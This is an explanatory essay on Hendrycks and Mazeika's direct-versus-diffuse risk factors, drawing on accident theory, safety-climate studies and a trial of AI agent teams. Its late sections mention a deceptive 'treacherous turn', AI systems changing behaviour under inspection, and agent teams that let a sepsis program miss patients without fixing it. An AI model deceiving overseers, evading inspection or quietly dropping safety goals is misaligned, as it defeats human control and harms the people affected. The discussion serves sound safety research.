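# Direct and diffuse contributing factors in Hendrycks and Mazeika's "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research"

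## The distinction and the paper it comes from

Research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) can lower risk in two ways. It can have a direct effect on a particular danger, for instance by making it harder for an AI system to deceive its operators. It can also improve the conditions under which people build and run such systems, such as how seriously a company's staff take safety or how much a safeguard costs. These conditions are diffuse factors, which change the chance of many failures without being the immediate cause of any one of them.

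The distinction, in this form, comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide released in June 2022 to help machine-learning researchers think clearly about existential risk. An existential risk, or x-risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Dan Hendrycks was then at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mantas Mazeika at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. They thought that much safety research aimed to reduce x-risk without an orderly way of analysing it, so they borrowed vocabulary from engineers who study how chemical plants and other dangerous systems fail. Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued the case for diffuse factors at greater length in a companion series of online posts, *Pragmatic AI Safety*.

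### Hazards, exposure and vulnerability

Hendrycks and Mazeika define a hazard as "a source of danger with the potential to harm". An inherent hazard is part of the system, like the toxic materials in a chemical plant. A systemic hazard comes from the people and institutions around the system, for example from poor management. Exposure is how much people, property or other systems come into contact with a hazard, and vulnerability is how easily the hazard can damage them. A failure mode is a particular way a system might fail.

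Hazard, exposure and vulnerability make up what the authors call a notional equation for the risk from a given hazard:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here means how severe and how common the danger is. The "×" means only that the terms interact, so the equation isn't meant for calculating a number. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of leaks from a chemical plant. The owner can reduce the risk by using less dangerous chemicals (a smaller hazard), building the plant far from where people live (less exposure) or giving the workers protective clothing (less vulnerability).

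A longer version of the equation divides the result by the ability to cope, which means recovering after an accident, as a town can after most chemical leaks. By definition, nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe, so the ability to cope falls to zero and, on Hendrycks and Mazeika's reading, the risk grows without limit. They conclude that no level of reliability is good enough to stop at. They measure reliability in "nines", where a system that succeeds with probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines. A 90% success rate is one nine, and 99.99% is four. Each additional nine cuts the chance of failure tenfold. On this reasoning, a gain in general reliability has value even if it removes no identifiable flaw.

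### The claim about direct effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika's central claim is that it is "simplistic to require that all work demonstrate that it reduces risks directly". They were objecting to the common practice of judging a safety project by asking which catastrophe it would prevent and by what steps. Anyone who judges projects this way assumes that a chain of causes runs from the research to the failure it prevents, and so overlooks conditions that have no fixed place in such a chain. The objection is based on a theory of accidents whose proponents distrust the search for a single root cause.

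The companion posts compare diffuse factors with smoking. Smoking does not always lead to cancer, and a smoker's cancer may have another cause, but quitting is still an obvious way to lower the risk. Similarly, a company with a careless attitude to safety may never have an accident, and an investigator may be unable to trace a given accident to that attitude, but the attitude can still matter a great deal.

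Hendrycks and Mazeika invite researchers to discuss contributing factors "even if their work does not fix a specific failure mode directly". They do not rank diffuse work above direct work or accept every link to safety, however remote. A researcher still has to name the factor and explain how the work changes it.

Some people think only work with direct, linear influence deserves support. Hendrycks records this view in the companion series, in a list of criticisms of research that helps operators read a model's uncertainty, many of whose benefits are indirect. The dispute is partly about standards of proof. Claims about a named failure are easier to check, so requiring direct influence keeps out researchers who present ordinary projects as safety work, but it also keeps out real improvements whose benefits are spread thinly over many failures.

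### What counts as direct and what as diffuse

The direct targets Hendrycks and Mazeika list are mostly things an AI system, or a person using one, might do. One is deception, since a system may mislead people when doing so serves its goal. Another is power-seeking, since influence and resources help with almost any goal. Proxy misspecification occurs when developers give a system a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as watch time in place of wellbeing, and the system pursues the stand-in at the expense of the real aim. The list also covers weaponised AI, hidden functions inside a model and "value lock-in", in which technology entrenches the values of one powerful group.

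The diffuse factors are the conditions in which people work. "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" begins with safety culture, which is the attitudes and beliefs about safety of the people who create a system. The second factor is the cost of safety features, since designers include more of them when the cost falls. It also matters whether there is a safety team, and how many people, how much computing power and how large a data-collection budget it has. Incentives determine whether researchers gain anything by improving safety when the work does not also make AI more capable. Another factor is how prudent and well informed leaders are. Pressure to deliver quickly or keep up with competitors can lead a team to cut corners and ignore troubling signs. Social pressure and regulation can counter this, though Hendrycks and Mazeika note that both often come after a failure.

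A longer list in the appendix adds certification, audits, whistleblowers, incident reports and operating procedures. It also includes habits of "high reliability organisations", which run hazardous operations with few catastrophes. Their staff study near-misses, rotate between jobs and practise responding to surprises.

None of these entries is a specific failure. With more computing power, a safety team might find a deceptive model, a security hole, or nothing. Computing power is a diffuse factor because it isn't tied to any one failure, which also makes its value hard to estimate in advance.

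The line between direct and diffuse factors is not perfectly sharp. In their definitions, Hendrycks and Mazeika mention safety culture and management as sources of systemic hazard, but they later class safety culture as a diffuse factor. If a bad safety culture is a hazard, improving it acts on a hazard and so looks like a direct effect. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, makes the difficulty worse by defining a hazard as any condition of a system that can lead to a loss but has not yet done so, and by counting organisational practices among such conditions. Hendrycks and Mazeika settle the matter by example rather than by definition, always listing the state of the organisation as a diffuse factor.

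Work on monitoring can have a direct or a diffuse effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika count a weakness in a detector of malicious use as a direct target, and "improved monitoring tools" as a diffuse factor. A researcher who closes a known gap in one detector therefore has a direct effect, while one who makes detectors in general more reliable has a diffuse effect.

### Anomaly detection as a worked example

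Hendrycks and Mazeika use anomaly detection as their running example. An anomaly detector flags inputs or behaviour unlike those a system normally encounters, so that a person can look at them or the system can switch to a cautious response. Hendrycks and Mazeika had previously worked with Thomas Dietterich to develop Outlier Exposure, which trains a detector on varied examples of unusual data to help it recognise kinds of anomaly it has never seen. The table sorts the main benefits that Hendrycks and Mazeika claim for Outlier Exposure and for anomaly detection in general.

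| Claimed benefit | Kind of effect | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of new hazards | Direct | Operators can step in before the system drifts into a more dangerous state, which reduces exposure |
| Detection of malicious use, colluding AI systems or unexpected goals | Direct | The detector flags a danger that the researcher can name in advance |
| Less alarm fatigue | Diffuse | Operators who trust their alarms are less likely to ignore a real one |
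| Cheaper safety features | Diffuse | Designers include more safeguards when each costs less |
| Easier inspection and maintenance | Diffuse | Routine checks cost less, so staff have less reason to skip them |
| Better incident reports and study of near-misses | Diffuse | Staff learn from events that almost ended badly |
| Defence in depth | Diffuse | An extra layer can catch what other safeguards miss |

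Alarm fatigue shows how a purely technical improvement can reduce risk by changing how people behave. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) calls for detectors that catch most real anomalies and raise few false alarms, so that operators do not start ignoring the alarms. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 events a day, one of which is dangerous, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Its operators face about 100 false alarms for every real one. A better algorithm that wrongly flags only 0.1% reduces that to about ten. Even if the new detector is no better at spotting the dangerous event, its operators are less likely to ignore an alarm about any of the hazards it covers.

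The evidence for the table's rows is uneven. Hendrycks and Mazeika have data on how well detectors spot anomalies, but they did not measure whether operators stay more alert or whether companies learn more from near-misses, so the diffuse benefits are predictions. The direct benefits are also conditional. Hendrycks lists the objection that a warning about a rogue AI system is useless if it comes too late for anyone to stop the system. Another objection is that a detector may expose a model's deception without making the model honest.

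### Technical work, systemic safety and mixed effects

Diffuse factors include engineering as well as policy, management and culture. Hendrycks and Mazeika list redundancy (similar components that back each other up), fail-safes, interlocks and loose coupling, which means connecting parts of a system so that one failure does not quickly set off others. Research on calibration, which brings a model's stated confidence into line with how often it is right, is mathematical work with a largely diffuse benefit. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare an overconfident model to a chemical plant with badly set dials, where the operators learn to ignore the readings, including the warning signs. Non-technical work can also address direct factors. For example, they note that policy can reduce the danger of weaponised AI, which is on their list of direct targets.

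The word "systemic" can cause a second misreading, because Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss diffuse factors under the heading "Systemic Factors" but also call a research area "systemic safety". The area comes from the 2021 paper, in which Hendrycks and colleagues divided safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. In the 2022 guide, Hendrycks and Mazeika tie each area to the risk equation. Robustness reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, and alignment reduces the hazards inherent in a model. Systemic safety addresses all three terms for risks that arise around the model. In practice, it means applying machine learning to a few problems outside the AI system: defending against cyberattacks, improving political leaders' decisions and, in the 2022 version, helping AI systems and humans cooperate.

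Systemic safety is thus a set of research topics, while diffuse factors are conditions that research on any topic might change. A program that stops thieves from copying a dangerous model falls under systemic safety but acts directly on a named hazard, whereas a larger budget for a company's safety team changes a diffuse factor but falls under none of the systemic-safety topics. The two overlap. Hendrycks writes that the systemic-safety topics also help to improve contributing factors, as a forecasting tool would if it made leaders more prudent. Hendrycks's later textbook, the AI Safety Book, covers the ideas in separate sections. *Systemic Factors* deals with models of how accidents happen, and *Systemic Safety* deals with the use of AI against threats such as cyberattacks and engineered pandemics.

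The distinction also applies to individual effects, so one paper can have both kinds. In an appendix, Hendrycks and Mazeika analyse five published papers with their questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, and enter both direct and diffuse effects for all five. One of the papers introduced a form of adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes. Its direct effect is to make models less vulnerable to manipulation. Hendrycks and Mazeika list defence in depth, safety culture (the paper gave other researchers a common measure to work with) and the cost of safety features among its diffuse effects, but they also report that the method makes training considerably more expensive and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. A paper can therefore make a diffuse factor worse, at least until later work brings the cost down.

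Another of the five contains a mathematical proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in a broad range of simple decision problems, the best strategy tends to involve gaining power. Hendrycks and Mazeika list power-seeking as its direct target, and safety culture and agreement among researchers as its diffuse effects. But a proof doesn't change any AI system, so it can reduce power-seeking only if researchers take it seriously and then build something. The direct effect therefore depends on the diffuse one.

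## Evidence from accident theory and accident investigations

Hendrycks and Mazeika defend work on diffuse factors by criticising the chain-of-events model, which treats an accident as a sequence of events that starts from a root cause. The accident theorist they rely on most is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, she gives a strict definition of the model, in which each event is necessary and sufficient for the next and investigators look for the root cause among the events.

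The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. A chain-of-events account starts with a deckhand who overslept and did not close the doors, then adds a bosun who did not check them and a captain in a hurry to leave. Leveson says it is arbitrary to choose one such event as the root cause, and notes that investigators usually pick an operator's mistake or a physical failure. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) reproduces a different analysis by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. He looked at separate decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each may have been sensible from the decision-maker's position, but nobody could see how they would combine.

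Hendrycks and Mazeika object that requiring a direct link to a failure "excludes nonlinear, remote, or indirect causes". One such cause is a feedback loop. Suppose a plant cuts maintenance, its sensors start giving false alarms, and operators stop reporting them. Managers see fewer reports, conclude the plant is in good order, and cut maintenance again, so no single event in the loop is the root cause.

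The objection is stronger against the search for a single root cause than against causal chains in general. Fault trees, a standard diagram of the ways a system can fail, already allow several causes to combine. In any given accident, a diffuse factor also has to act through particular events, such as a manager turning down a request. Researchers often can't predict these events, so it is unreasonable to demand that they name them, but this doesn't show that the factor matters much. Leveson herself presents accident models as tools, with "no right or wrong model, only comparative effectiveness and usefulness".

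### Theories of accidents in complex systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought that two properties make a system dangerous. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, where one process follows another with too little slack for anyone to step in. In a system with both, small failures will eventually combine and spread before the operators work out what is happening. Perrow wrote of Three Mile Island, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (*Normal Accidents*, quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019). He called such accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent.

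Todd La Porte, a political scientist, and his colleagues studied organisations that did dangerous work but had few accidents, including aircraft carriers and US air traffic control. They found that these organisations had technical expertise, stable procedures, a high priority on safety and a habit of learning from problems. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. In the title of his 1996 article, which Hendrycks and Mazeika cite, La Porte describes high reliability organisations as "unlikely, demanding, and at risk".

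In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine, argued that complex systems always contain many small flaws and keep running because people and safeguards make up for them. He rejected the idea of a root cause because a catastrophe needs several flaws to combine. He also warned that people who know how a case ended overestimate how clearly the staff could have seen it coming.

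In Leveson's own theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident is a failure to enforce a safety constraint, a condition that must always hold. For example, two aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and the power must be off when the door to a high-voltage source is open. Controllers at every level, from software and pilots up to managers and regulators, enforce the constraints. Each controller gives instructions to the level below, receives feedback and acts on a "process model" of the system's state, and accidents often happen when that model is wrong.

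Leveson and colleagues use the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 as an example. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during descent, they produced a brief false signal, as engineers expected. The software registered the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, and the craft crashed. Every part had met its specification. The designers had missed an interaction between the legs and the software, so more reliable parts would not have helped.

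"Control" in STAMP includes culture, law, insurance and incentives as well as valves and software. In Leveson's theory, diffuse factors therefore help keep the constraints in force or let them weaken. Rasmussen described how organisations drift towards a state in which a small deviation is enough to cause a catastrophe, so that if one event had not set off the accident, another would have.

### Where the theories disagree

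Hendrycks and Mazeika draw on all four theorists as if they agreed. They cite Perrow's book and Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* for the statement that established safety concepts have let many industries run complex systems "without catastrophes", but Perrow argued nearly the opposite. If he was right, a better safety culture could make an accident in a complex, tightly coupled system less likely but could never make the system safe, and it might be prudent not to build it.

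Leveson and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the systems most prone to accidents, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. He put manufacturing among the least prone, though it includes oil refineries and chemical plants, many of which have poor safety records. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly from how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular. Leveson and colleagues add that designers can choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes.

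They find La Porte's school too optimistic because it studied unusually favourable cases. The organisations it studied understood their technology almost completely and changed it slowly. In peacetime a carrier can cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence, so safety seldom conflicts with the mission. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original researchers studied subunits such as flight operations rather than whole organisations, and that these subunits do not necessarily represent the carrier, let alone the navy.

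Accident theorists disagree about redundancy, the first safe design principle Hendrycks and Mazeika list. La Porte saw it as a mark of reliable organisations, but Perrow thought that backups add complexity and encourage people to take risks. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a backup rubber seal in each joint of its booster rockets. Managers relied on the backup when they approved a launch in cold weather in 1986, but both seals failed together and the shuttle broke up. Leveson and colleagues conclude that redundancy protects against random failures of parts but not against design errors, and they rank it among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe.

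The distinction between reliability and safety also matters for the "nines of reliability". Engineers define reliability as the chance that a component does what its specification requires. By that measure, reactors of the Chernobyl design are highly reliable, with a calculated 10,000 years between failures. More nines make an AI system safer only if "success" means avoiding harm in the whole system. If it means scoring well on a specified task, a developer could add several nines without reducing the danger.

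### The loss of *Columbia*

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle *Columbia* launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the front edge of the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the damage and melted its aluminium frame. The shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, led by retired admiral Harold Gehman, published its report that August. It established the physical cause from launch film, sensor readings and recovered debris. Engineers also fired a piece of foam at a wing panel at about 850 kilometres an hour, making a hole about 40 centimetres across.

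The board then asked why NASA had kept flying with a known fault. NASA's design rules prohibited the tank from shedding foam, but it had shed foam on more than 80% of the flights for which there were pictures. Because the shuttles returned, managers began to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, two missions before *Columbia*'s last, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster, and managers let the next flights go ahead before anyone had solved the problem. Leveson and colleagues point out that, in STAMP's terms, the managers had a faulty process model.

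While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers made three separate requests for pictures of the wing, and managers did not obtain them. The board blamed barriers to communication, an informal chain of command and reliance on past success. It traced these to years of tight budgets and schedule pressure. NASA wanted to complete a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and had given shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline.

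The board gave the organisational causes as much weight as the foam, and warned that another accident was likely if NASA fixed only the tank. It recommended an independent authority over technical standards, funded from outside the shuttle programme.

The *Columbia* board had stronger evidence for the physical cause of the accident than for the organisational causes. It could test the physical cause by firing foam at a wing, but it could not rerun the mission with a different culture. For the organisational causes it relied on interviews, emails, records of meetings and NASA's history, especially the similarities to *Challenger*. The refusal to get pictures of the wing is the best supported of these causes, because it was a specific decision with a plausible alternative. NASA analysts working for the board judged that a rescue by the shuttle *Atlantis* would have been difficult but feasible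 if managers had recognised the damage early. The causal chain from budget cuts in the 1990s to the hole in the wing is much longer, and at each step NASA's staff could have acted differently under the same pressure.

### What investigations can establish

The case of *Columbia* makes it hard to believe that organisational conditions played no part, but it provides much less evidence about how much they raise the risk. NASA completed 87 missions between *Challenger* and *Columbia*'s last flight, with many of the same pressures and habits for much of that time. That record is consistent with these conditions raising the chance of disaster from very small to small, but also with their making little difference.

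Collecting more accidents doesn't solve the problem. The University of Bristol's *Minimising the Risks of Major Industrial Accidents* reports a study of twelve major events, several of them in the petrochemical and nuclear industries. The researchers found ten recurring themes, including leadership, attitudes to operations and commercial pressure. Managers can use these themes to decide where to look, but the study covered only failures, so it can't show whether the themes are less common in organisations that avoided accidents.

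Suppose that a share *a* of organisations with a major accident had a poor safety culture, and a share *b* of comparable organisations without one did too. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of an accident with and without a poor culture, is then:

[a / (1 − a)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)]

If 90% of organisations that had accidents had a poor culture (*a*), and 30% of those without accidents did (*b*), the odds of an accident are 21 times as high with a poor culture. If *b* is also 90%, the odds are the same with or without one. Investigators estimate *a* but seldom have any figure for *b*. Researchers on high reliability organisations chose organisations with good records, so they have figures for *b* but seldom have one for *a*. Researchers can't simply combine the two sets of cases, because an aircraft carrier and a chemical plant differ in much more than culture.

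The smoking analogy in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, which Leveson also uses, shows the need for a comparison group. Doctors discovered that smoking causes lung cancer by comparing smokers with non-smokers, not by studying the histories of cancer patients alone. Statistical studies of safety culture attempt the same kind of comparison for workplaces.

Hindsight distorts even the estimate of *a*. Engineers in a large organisation raise many worries that come to nothing. The requests for pictures of *Columbia*'s wing stand out because the wing had a hole in it, and few people would have remembered them if the shuttle had landed safely. Leveson and colleagues make a similar point about operators who ignore procedures. Doing so prevents some accidents and causes others, and usually people can tell which only from the outcome.

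Investigators also tend to find the kinds of cause their theories lead them to look for. The *Columbia* board consulted specialists in normal accidents and high reliability organisations, as well as Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who wrote the best-known study of the *Challenger* launch. Its findings apply those theories well but do not test them independently. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Leveson asked whether competition with Airbus, a lack of resources at the regulator and changes in certification had contributed. She did not yet have any accident reports and said she was speculating. Her suspicion about commercial pressure held up. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes how this pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work. A good theory directs investigators to real causes, but an investigator who always looks for commercial pressure will nearly always find some.

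Simulation can substitute for the missing comparisons, but its results depend on the modeller's assumptions. Leveson and colleagues modelled NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, from Congress down to individual engineering processes. In the model, trying to speed up development made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because rushed work had to be redone. Early attention to safety improved both schedule and budget. The simulation shows how pressure could backfire, but these findings come from a model rather than from observing a real programme.

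### The source of the safety-culture quotation

Quoting Leveson, Hendrycks and Mazeika call safety culture "the most important to fix" to avoid more accidents. They cite "Introduction to STAMP", a presentation she gave at a 2020 workshop on her method. The claim is an expert's judgement, not the result of a study that measured several factors and found culture to be the largest.

The judgement deserves some weight because of the experience behind it. In *Designing an Effective SMS*, a later talk on safety management systems, Leveson (2025) lists what she has learned in 45 years of work on system safety. She begins by observing that some organisations have many accidents and others few or none. This is at least an informal comparison of good and bad records, but it does not separate culture from other differences between the organisations, such as how dangerous their work is.

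Leveson's other teaching gives less support for putting culture first. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare state that accidents "almost always" involve safety culture problems, but the same list includes operator error, flawed management decisions, equipment flaws and weak regulation. If all five are nearly always present, their presence cannot show which matters most. In the blog post *Thoughts on STAMP* (2020), someone who attended the workshop writes that Leveson's talks left them with the sense that most accidents come from hazards the system's designers had failed to control.

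Culture may partly result from the other factors. Leveson and colleagues write that managers can change a safety culture by redesigning the context in which people work, including policies and procedures. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers talk about culture as though it were an operating system they could install. On this view, a company that wants to improve its culture has to start by changing something more concrete, such as who can stop a launch.

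### Whether the lessons carry over to AI

Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. One example is a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing its path. Tesla's first statement described a short chain of events in which neither the driver nor Autopilot noticed the white trailer against a bright sky, so neither braked. US investigators also blamed the design, which let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe turns their findings into constraints. The car must prevent prolonged inattention, and its vision system should operate only where its errors cannot create a hazard.

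The same approach also applies to harms that don't involve a crash. Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud, in part through automated risk scores. Dobbe points out that the system had no model of what a false accusation would do to a family and no safeguard against false accusations, problems that a more accurate algorithm would not have fixed.

*Unsafe at any AUC* argues that lessons from older technologies apply to AI despite its novelty. Databases and operating systems also surprised their makers, yet large internet companies learned to run them reliably through "site reliability engineering". Under this method, leaders agree in advance how much failure they will accept and delay new features when a service exceeds the limit. The example shows that software companies can bind themselves to a safety rule. But the method depends on some failure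 being tolerable, and the failures it deals with usually cause downtime or missing data. *Unsafe at any AUC* rejects the framing of existential risk altogether, so its argument for applying these lessons to AI does not extend to the catastrophes that concern Hendrycks and Mazeika.

Older industries learned largely from accidents, but nobody can learn from an existential one. Companies can still study smaller failures and near-misses, as airlines do, which helps if those failures resemble the large one. It would help much less with the "treacherous turn" that Hendrycks and Mazeika describe, in which a deceptive system behaves well until it can escape human control, because such a system might produce few relevant near-misses.

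The other obstacle is intelligence. Two of the conditions for control in Leveson's theory, as Dobbe lists them, are that the controller can observe the state of the system and has a model of how it works. Unlike a valve, an AI system might change its behaviour when it is inspected, much as Volkswagen's engines cut their emissions only during tests, which is the comparison Hendrycks and Mazeika use. A system more capable than its operators could prevent them from meeting either condition. Leveson counts deliberate harm as a loss, and security analysts use a version of her method, but they plan for human attackers.

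Neither obstacle affects the developers. The people who train AI systems and decide when to release them work to deadlines, rely on colleagues to report problems and can get used to a fault that has not yet hurt anyone. Accident research applies to them much as it did to NASA's managers, however capable the system they are building. It gives much less reason to think that a well-run organisation could control a system that was trying to deceive it.

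## Evidence from surveys, experiments and AI companies

Industrial psychologists can survey many workplaces and compare the answers with injury records, a comparison that accident investigators lack. Their questionnaires measure safety climate, which is workers' shared view of how important safety is where they work. In a typical item, workers report whether their supervisor insists on protective equipment even when it is uncomfortable. Safety culture also includes assumptions that people rarely put into words, so a questionnaire captures only part of it.

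### Surveys and injury records

In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, a meta-analysis of such surveys, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) noticed that many researchers who claimed to show the effect of climate on injuries had counted injuries from before the survey. A worker who has just seen a colleague break an arm will probably think less of the company's safety policy, so in these studies the injuries may have changed the climate. Researchers still use this design. For example, *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes* relates the views of 17,627 US firefighters to their injuries over the previous 12 months.

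Beus and colleagues separated the studies by timing. In 11 samples where the survey came first, the correlation between a group's safety climate and its later injuries was −0.24. (Zero would mean no linear relationship, and −1 would mean a perfect one, with injuries falling as climate improved.) In ten samples where the injuries came first, the correlation was −0.29. Injuries predicted climate slightly better than climate predicted injuries, but Beus and colleagues call the difference very small, and the margins of error overlap. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke, which mixed individual and group results, found the reverse. Safety climate and injuries probably affect each other.

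A correlation of −0.24 is modest. Squaring it gives about 0.06, so differences in climate are associated with about 6% of the variation in injuries. This correlation is an average, and Beus and colleagues estimate that the correlation in a particular setting could lie between −0.65 and 0.18. Workers' belief that managers were committed to safety, one part of climate, predicted fewer injuries more consistently, with a correlation of −0.30 and a range that excluded zero.

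These correlations could still have other causes. A rich company may buy safer machines and also treat its staff better. Some questionnaires asked how dangerous the job was, which depends more on the type of work, such as oil drilling or firefighting, than on climate, and these questions inflated some of the correlations. Under-reporting may weaken the correlations instead. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that workers leave up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses unreported, partly because they fear punishment. A company that frightens its workers could therefore have a poor climate and a falsely good safety record.

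Safety climate is more closely related to how people work than to whether they get hurt. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, found that safety knowledge and motivation had the strongest links to safe behaviour, with climate close behind. Beus and colleagues note that these links were stronger than those they found between climate and later injuries. This is consistent with climate acting through behaviour, because luck also affects whether a careless act hurts anyone. Beus and colleagues also found that climate predicted injuries less well over longer periods, so a survey of an AI company this year might reveal little about its chance of a disaster in five years.

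### Texas City

Injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board called for an independent review of the company's safety culture, and BP set up a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel interviewed staff, visited refineries, ran a survey and reviewed documents (Rodriguez, 2011).

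The Baker Panel distinguished personal safety (preventing injuries such as falls and cuts) from process safety (keeping dangerous chemicals under control). BP had greatly improved its personal injury rates before the explosion. The panel concluded, in a passage Izundu quotes, that BP had wrongly taken this improvement as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. Gloves and handrails prevent common injuries but don't control the pressure in a tank. Explosions are rare, so a plant can have a good injury record for years while the danger of an explosion grows.

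Like the *Columbia* board, the panel had no comparison group. But one clear case is enough to support its point about injury rates, and that point weakens any inference from the surveys to catastrophes. In studies that included minor injuries, Beus and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.24 between injuries and earlier climate, before correcting for measurement error. In studies that counted only injuries needing more than basic first aid, the correlation was −0.08. The second figure comes from only two small samples, so the difference may be due to chance, and there is little evidence about serious harm. An AI company would repeat BP's mistake if it took a fall in offensive answers as evidence that it could contain a model with dangerous abilities.

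### Trials in workplaces

Researchers can determine the direction of influence by changing the safety climate themselves. Zohar and Polachek (2014) did this in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, at a company that made steel and aluminium sections for large structures. Its manufacturing division had 364 workers in 26 teams. The researchers chose half the supervisors at random to receive feedback, and replaced one who declined.

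Callers phoned workers at random times and asked about their last conversation with their supervisor, including whether he had seemed to care about their safety and how much he had talked about speed. Each supervisor in the feedback group then had two sessions, six weeks apart, with a graduate student who had trained for about an hour. In each session, he saw a bar chart of his team's answers and set himself goals.

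The average climate score rose from 3.32 to 3.93 on a five-point scale in the feedback teams and from 3.19 to 3.29 in the other teams. Two outside safety consultants, who did not know which teams were in which group, also inspected every team's work for hazards before and after. Their average rating rose from 6.0 to 7.8 out of ten in the feedback teams and fell from 6.2 to 6.1 in the others.

The inspections are the best evidence in the trial, because workers who knew about the project might have given kinder answers on a questionnaire. However, Zohar and Polachek did not count injuries, and after the company changed owners they cancelled a follow-up planned for a year later. Supervisors who received feedback also put less emphasis on speed, and their workers reported a lighter workload. The researchers give no figures for output, so the trial doesn't show whether the extra safety reduced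 it, which a company racing its competitors would want to know.

Zohar and Polachek cite earlier meta-analyses in which safety climate predicted safety at least as well as any other known indicator, including unguarded machinery. But a good predictor isn't always the best thing to change. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies, including 16 randomised trials. Engineering controls such as machine guards reduced injuries most, especially when no one had to decide to use them. Efforts to improve safety climate had modest effects over short periods, and there was limited evidence that more intensive counselling had a stronger effect.

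These results only partly support the case for working on diffuse factors. Measures aimed at a whole group or organisation worked better than attempts to change individual behaviour, as Hendrycks and Mazeika would expect. But Dyreborg and colleagues also found that the less effective programmes often used one general method, such as safety training, to prevent every kind of injury without addressing specific hazards, which is much like working on diffuse factors. For ordinary injuries, at least, the review gives little support to Leveson's judgement that culture is the most important thing to fix.

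Culture, budgets and regulation still affect whether a manager buys the machine guard. The comparison also favours engineering controls because factories have good ones. AI developers have no safeguard against deception as dependable as a machine guard, so they rely more on people to notice problems and act on them.

### Experiments on teams of AI agents

Researchers can assign roles and norms to teams of AI agents, though they can't assign cultures to AI companies at random. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that behave well alone also behave well in a team. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases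 and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both. In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a project-manager agent divided it among eight coders. The researchers ran each set-up about 30 times with each of five Claude models from Anthropic.

Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. With two of the weaker models, the gap was about five points or less. In a second task, where agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A model's behaviour alone or in one team was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another team.

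Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, and when they saw that it was missing patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the models, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap. This figure is less certain than the gap itself because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, and the AI model that labelled the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

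Group chats and peer review did not reliably close the gap. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close it either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, worked better, though not with every model. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager worked most reliably. No program could meet both goals, so catching more sepsis meant spending more on treatment.

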